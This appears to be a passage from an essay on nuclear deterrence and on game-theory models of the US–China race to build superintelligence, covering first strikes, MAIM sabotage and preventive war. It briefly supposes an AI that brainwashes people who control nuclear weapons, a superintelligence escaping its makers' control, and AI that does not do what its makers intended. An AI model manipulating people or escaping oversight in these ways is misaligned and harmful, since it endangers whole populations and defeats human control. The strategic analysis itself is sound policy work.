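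Fearon doubts that anyone can plan around this possibility. He argues that if superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, there are infinitely many threats and no defence against them. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who control nuclear weapons, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. This is a fair point about policy, but it doesn't make an unknown route improbable. We can say only that any new method would still have to stop every weapon, or everyone who could fire one, before anybody reacted.

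How much time a defender has depends on whether the attacker needs new hardware. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI produces a military advantage with how quickly rivals adapt. Rivals would see new satellites, interceptors and fleets of underwater drones years before these were ready, but they might not notice that an AI had suddenly become much better at interpreting images and signals its owner already collected. Such a breakthrough is the most plausible cause of a dangerous period of vulnerability, even if nets and decoys could end it within months.

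A leader would also have to be willing to attack during the window. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it and launch hundreds of warheads on that basis. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. This is only limited evidence of restraint, because the Americans had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and could not have been sure of winning.

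Better accuracy might weaken the moral objection to a first strike. Pimpale argues that precise missiles could destroy silos with small warheads that produce little fallout, killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Governments have started wars that killed more people than that.

### Accepting some damage

A government might attack even if it expected less than complete success. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes a decisive advantage, where a state is almost certain to win, from an overwhelming one, where it also suffers almost no harm. He thinks even a very advanced attempt to disable a rival's arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. The attacker might still win the war in some sense.

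Nuclear strategists have argued for decades about the value of a strike that destroys most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons is nearly worthless, because the other 10 per cent would devastate the United States. US policy has long aimed to limit the damage anyway, on the view that losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20.

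The formula for the greatest risk a player will accept shows where the two sides disagree. In the table, winning is still worth 1 and conceding −1, and damage is assumed to be proportional to the number of warheads that land. The columns differ only in how bad full retaliation is.

| Warheads that land | Limit if full retaliation is −10 | Limit if full retaliation is −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 0.2% |
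| 100 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 100% | 2% |
| 2 | No limit | 18% |

If full retaliation is only ten times as bad as conceding, a strike that destroys 90 per cent of the enemy's weapons removes the attacker's reason to give way. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the same strike raises the risk the attacker will accept to just 2 per cent. The second column is probably closer to how most leaders see an ordinary dispute. The table also understates the harm to the attacker, because the first few warheads would hit the largest cities and do more than their share of the damage.

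The defender's stakes matter as well. A government that believes it is fighting for its survival might accept a 91 per cent risk, so an attacker willing to accept 33 per cent instead of 18 would still back down first. Limiting damage lets the attacker outlast such a defender only when very few warheads can get through.

### Small arsenals

An attacker has a much better chance against a small nuclear power. The table shows the chance of destroying every target if the attempts are independent.

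| Number of targets | 90% chance each | 99% chance each | 99.9% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | Almost none | 13% | 82% |
| 600 | Almost none | 0.2% | 55% |

AI could therefore weaken North Korea's deterrent long before it threatened Russia's or China's. North Korea probably has around 50 warheads, fewer places to hide them than China has, and no missile submarines that could stay at sea safely for long. Even a modest missile defence could stop a few surviving missiles. Britain is also vulnerable because it has only four missile submarines, and often only one is on patrol. An enemy that could track that submarine and hit the others in port could destroy Britain's nuclear force.

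A shift of this kind would change who can coerce whom, although not between great powers, and it might be dangerous. The Modern War Institute points out that South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, already plans to attack the North's missiles with conventional ones, and that using better AI to track the North's missiles could make a crisis there less stable. North Korea would have reason to fire its missiles early, before they could be destroyed.

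### How nuclear forces are changing

China is leaving the group of countries with small nuclear arsenals. By the Pentagon's estimates, it had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and will have more than 1,000 by 2030. It has built about 320 new missile silos in its northern deserts. Silos are easy to find by satellite, but an attacker has to use at least one accurate warhead on each, and China could launch the missiles before those warheads arrived. This build-up makes a disarming strike much harder. It began before the current wave of AI, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

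Russia has concentrated on weapons that avoid missile defences, including Poseidon, which President Putin said it had tested successfully in October 2025. Fearon attributes these projects partly to Russian worries about American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the treaty that had limited it. Russia has therefore already responded in the way Fearon expects of a state that fears for its deterrent.

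The United States is developing several systems that a disarming strike would need, though it describes them as defensive or as surveillance tools. Its Golden Dome programme includes interceptors in space. According to Pimpale, the United States also plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028 and funds research on underwater drones that could follow submarines. None of these is close to the scale he describes, but planners in Moscow and Beijing have to prepare for the 2030s and may assume that the systems will be able to support a disarming strike by then.

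New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, says the United States, Russia and China are quickly adding AI to their nuclear systems without having agreed on what human control means in practice.

### False beliefs about a disarming strike

Governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and those beliefs may be wrong. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' book, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close anyone is to building it. The book's editors conclude that a belief in new capabilities can be as destabilising as the capabilities themselves. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.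 China could expect this even if Fearon is right that its missiles would still protect it.

A false belief about a rival's AI could lead a government to act on a false alarm. During a crisis, a government might think that its rival has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking on any given day. Its warning system always detects a real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 100. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about 9 per cent, and the government can wait. If it then hears a report, which may be completely wrong, that the rival's AI can find all its launchers, it might raise its estimate of an attack to 1 in 50. The same alarm would then have a 67 per cent chance of being real, and the government would also believe that it will lose its weapons if it waits.

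Fearon considers a planned attack unlikely because few political goals would be worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Some steps that protect a deterrent make such a crisis more dangerous. Launchers that move more often have more accidents, officers with authority to fire may misjudge a situation, and missiles on high alert leave leaders only minutes to decide.

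Uncertainty can also hold an attacker back. If AI produces enough decoys and false signals, no government can be sure that it has found all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, and a cautious one will not attack. The Modern War Institute considers both effects possible and does not claim to know which would be larger. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that the balance may depend on how confident nuclear states are that they could retaliate. The more confident they are, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that let a war escalate at machine speed. An American government could damage that confidence in Beijing and Moscow by boasting of an AI wonder weapon, even if it didn't have one.

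## Which game the race to build AI resembles

In a nuclear crisis, both sides already have weapons, and the danger is that one side will use them within days. A race to build superintelligence would last years, and an accident with the technology could ruin both sides even if neither attacked. The United States and China could therefore be playing chicken over Taiwan and a different game in AI development.

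Which game the race resembles depends on what people believe about AI. The tables below all use the same invented values so that these beliefs can be compared. Winning the race is worth 1 to a state, losing it is worth −1, and a disaster that ruins both states is worth −10 to each. If neither state builds superintelligence, both get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The payoffs are averages, with state A's listed first.

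### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose racing carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, whether one state races or both do. A state that races alone then gets 0.45 on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10).

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1.45, 0.45 |
| A races | 0.45, −1.45 | −0.5, −0.5 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get −0.5, though both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it follows from the belief that the prize is large and disaster unlikely. A treaty would need strong enforcement, because each state would gain by breaking it even if the other complied.

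Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then reject that case. They think its supporters may overrate the prize. They also argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, which a payoff table of simultaneous choices leaves out. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, also classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

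Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give an exact condition. In their model, one of two countries develops AGI and gets A, while the other gets B. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

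(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 per cent. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16. Both countries accelerate if c is less than 16, but if c is more, each prefers the baseline as long as the other keeps to it. So a country has little reason to accelerate, even for a huge prize, if doing so hardly changes its chance of being first.

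Countries make this choice repeatedly, so what they earn from AI before AGI arrives also matters. If c is 10 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, keeping to the baseline has to earn a country about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 6 more, so restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. This condition is also hard to meet because a faster developer would normally expect to earn more. Abraham and colleagues find that threatening to accelerate for ever after any breach can help sustain restraint, provided that countries value the future enough and gain more from mutual restraint than from racing each other.

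*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intended. In both RAND papers, the prospect of cooperation depends mainly on how large the shared danger is compared with the advantage of being ahead.

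### The stag hunt

If the risk of disaster is 20 per cent instead of 5, a state no longer gains by racing alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2.8, −1.2 |
| A races | −1.2, −2.8 | −2, −2 |

Each side now does best to hold back if its rival does, but still does best to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. The first name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone.

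*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, calculates the risk of disaster at which one game turns into the other. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a disaster, that risk is W/(W + D), or about 9 per cent with the values used here. It does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. The essay replies to a claim that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". That would be right only if the harm of a disaster were no greater than the value of winning. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run two of the leading AI companies, have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

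Restraint can still be hard to achieve just above the crossing point. At a risk of 10 per cent, a state should hold back only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that its rival will too. At 20 per cent, it needs to be only 40 per cent sure.

The formula also connects the race to the balance of power, because winning is worth much less if Fearon is right that even AGI would not let a state dictate to a nuclear-armed rival. If winning is worth 0.2 and losing −0.2, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk passes 2 per cent. People who hold the continuity claim therefore have less reason to race than people who expect world domination.

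*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, but it starts from the main assumption of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It argues that this assumption makes racing self-defeating. A rival that shared the assumption might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat any army would be a mortal threat if its makers lost control of it, and it would probably have to improve so fast that they had little time to learn how to control it. Even if they did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own government.

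One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows how a state could still choose to race. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will build. Inspections that cut the chance of China building it from 20 per cent to 5 would reverse the decision. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful at present, since the companies that train the most advanced models also sell them to the public.

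Babic and Wong (2026) also defend the stag hunt in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, but for a different reason. They compare a true race to the game of chicken in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, and say AI is different because one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it. For example, anyone can run DeepSeek's models. Both countries would gain from trade in AI and from preventing dangerous mistakes.

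This is a good argument about commercial AI, but it does not settle whether states will race for military power. Two states can use the same model without harming each other, but at most one of them can have a decisive advantage over the other. Whether a game is a stag hunt depends on the order of its payoffs, and being able to share a technology does not determine that order.

### When racing becomes chicken

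Two hurried developers have more chances to cause an accident than one, and a close race gives each a reason to skip safety tests. The tables so far leave out this added danger, as do Abraham and colleagues, who assume that one accelerating country is enough to impose the full harm on both. Suppose instead that the risk is 5 per cent if one state races and 30 per cent if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
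|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1.45, 0.45 |
| A races | 0.45, −1.45 | −3, −3 |

This is a game of chicken, in which each state wants to race if the other holds back but would rather lose than join a race that may ruin both, so each wants the other to slow down first. With these values, the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken once the risk from a two-sided race passes 14.5 per cent. The RAND example also becomes chicken if c is 10 when one country accelerates and 30 when both do.

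Chicken and the stag hunt call for opposite policies. In a stag hunt, a government benefits from convincing its rival that it will hold back. In chicken, that encourages the rival to race, so a government benefits from seeming determined never to slow down. If the United States promised to win no matter what, China might give way in chicken, but in a stag hunt the promise would start the race that both countries wanted to avoid.

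*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), builds a fuller model in which states again fear a shared disaster. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of it, and more powerful versions make both winning and disaster more likely. A state's payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, where e measures the enmity between the two states. Because e lies between 0 and 1, disaster is always worse than losing.

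The main result depends on enmity, e. In a simplified case, a state is behind and will certainly lose if it does nothing. If e is 0.3, gambling makes sense only if victory is at least 2.3 times as likely as disaster. If e is 0.9, gambling makes sense even when disaster is nearly nine times as likely as victory. A capable laggard with a bitter enemy is therefore especially dangerous, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to win, it waits, and catching up raises the risk. Export controls that keep China only a little behind while making it more hostile might produce the first, more dangerous situation.

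Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if the risk per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, they become much more cautious. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further cuts would lower the total risk again.

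In chicken, one side may slow down while the other does not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar outcome when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it fears disaster and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The paper assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of researchers. Both states pause if they think catastrophe would be bad enough. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but their model also produces races when fear of the rival outweighs fear of disaster.

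In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies, though they think their results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster becomes more likely the further the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, both keep pace with safety research. At levels in between, either outcome can last. In the cautious outcome, a leader that is far enough ahead stops and waits, even though its rival keeps racing to catch up. The pause works because the danger depends only on the most advanced system.

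Secrecy makes such restraint harder. A company that can hide a new system until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. In September 2026, Amodei appealed for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of several rival companies supported the appeal. For a slowdown to work, the companies would need to know about one another's unreleased models as well as the public ones.

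### A race that nobody can stop

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published an argument that the United States and China are in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives the mathematics. In the table, the risk is still 20 per cent, as in the stag hunt, but somebody is assumed to deploy superintelligence whatever happens. If both states hold back today, one of them deploys it soon afterwards at the same risk, with each equally likely to be first.

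| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | −2, −2 | −2.8, −1.2 |
| A races | −1.2, −2.8 | −2, −2 |

This game differs from the stag hunt only in the result of mutual restraint, but that change makes racing each state's best choice whatever the other does. Both states race even though they expect every outcome to be bad. A worse disaster would not stop them, because both would suffer it equally. Going first would still be worth 1.6 more than coming second, even if disaster were valued at −1,000.

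In Tan's own model, deploying AGI costs I. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster with harm D. A safe system is worth V to the winner, who takes everything. A state deploys to pre-empt its rival once V reaches I/π, but it expects to gain from deploying only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 10, π is 80 per cent and D is 100, these thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. The suicide region is the range between them, where a state deploys a system that it expects to make it worse off. Raising D to 1,000 raises the upper threshold to 262.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

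A nuclear standoff is different because a state that waits survives. Striking first therefore risks the full harm of a war that waiting would have avoided, so the worse the war would be, the stronger the deterrent.

One remedy in the model is to share the prize. With D at 100, guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent of the prize makes the two thresholds equal, which eliminates the region between them. But the loser would have to trust a state that had just become much stronger. A state's confidence in its own safety standards makes the race worse. If it thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, going first is worth an extra 10, enough to offset the whole cost of deployment.

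The suicide region depends on the assumption that restraint cannot last. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while his model describes a race already under way. But he also assumes that safety improves with research time, so an agreed delay would reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a pause by the leader alone reduces it. The disagreement is therefore more about whether governments can make a pause last than about how terrible a disaster would be.

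### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter states from racing through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They think the AI powers are already in this position, because no great power would accept a rival controlling superintelligence or failing to control it.

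The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would learn about the project, then insiders or hackers would quietly spoil its training. If that failed, the rival could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and spies could still get in. To keep the threats from causing a war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing on what each step means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

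In the prisoner's dilemma table, the threat of sabotage reduces the benefit of racing alone. Suppose the racing state loses 1 from sabotage. If sabotage succeeds more than 31 per cent of the time, racing alone is worth less than holding back. But the other state must be willing to carry out the threat, which raises the problem of brinkmanship again. If sabotage works half the time and might start a war as bad as the AI disaster, that state should attempt it only if the risk of war is below about 8 per cent. Quiet hacking might meet that condition, but bombing a nuclear power's data centres probably would not.

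Michael Mazarr of RAND raises several other objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. AI will probably improve through many small steps, so no obvious moment would justify an attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to start a war over. A state might also race ahead in the hope of becoming too strong to attack. Each side would watch the other so nervously that they could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

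Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Nuclear deterrence lasted because each side could retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on attacking first. He wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI, while they improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI and make their data centres and infrastructure harder to disrupt.

The objection about targets is weaker than the one about timing, because hackers might need to spoil only one large training run. But they would have to know which run mattered. Attacking every suspicious run would put them in constant covert conflict with the other country, and if they waited for proof, they might act too late. MAIM could delay a project, but it looks too unreliable to be the main way to prevent a race.

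### Preventive attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that any state racing to build superintelligence faces a trap. Rivals that can spy on its project can keep up by stealing the results, and rivals that cannot may attack before the project succeeds. The state avoids this danger only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean, do not know how close it is, or expect to win themselves.

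Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined the risk of preventive conflict in a 2025 RAND working paper. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support their doubt that the United States or China would go to war over apparently harmless activity in a nuclear-armed country. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and an attack might not eliminate the programme. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict and Hendrycks's at the high end.

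History supports the low end, though not conclusively. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. An attack on Chinese data centres today would be far more dangerous. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk if it could see its rival's AI improving itself very rapidly, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

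The United States could try to reduce the fear by showing that it would not use superintelligence to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest explain that such a promise is hard to believe because a government that meant to break it could behave well until it had the advantage, and a sincere government might change its mind or lose an election. They think modest reassurance could still help, because a rival would also be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible and whether the United States was about to get one.

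### What each side believes about the other

The tables assume that both states agree about their chances. Rendall and colleagues doubt that they would, partly because a state may not know that hackers have already compromised its systems. Both states could enter a confrontation expecting to win. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a state that puts its chance of winning above 76 per cent prefers racing over mutual restraint. If both states put their chances that high, at least one of them is wrong, but neither wants an agreement.

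The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If China puts the risk of disaster at 20 per cent and the United States puts it at 5 per cent, the United States races regardless of what China does. China would have preferred mutual restraint, but its best reply is to race too. The game is a stag hunt only if both governments take the risk seriously.

There is little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story of this race. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Beijing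 has also restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which it probably would not have done if it expected the next year or two to decide the balance of power.

Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues note that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But that was one company's plan, and American companies have similar ones. The Chinese government could also have a secret project, but it would have to run on much less computing power than the leading American companies have.

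The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed some advanced chips to go to China. But in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues warn that such talk could persuade China to start racing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power, so Beijing may not distinguish a company's ambitions from those of the American government. Given the values in the stag hunt table, China should race if it thinks the chance of American restraint is below 40 per cent.
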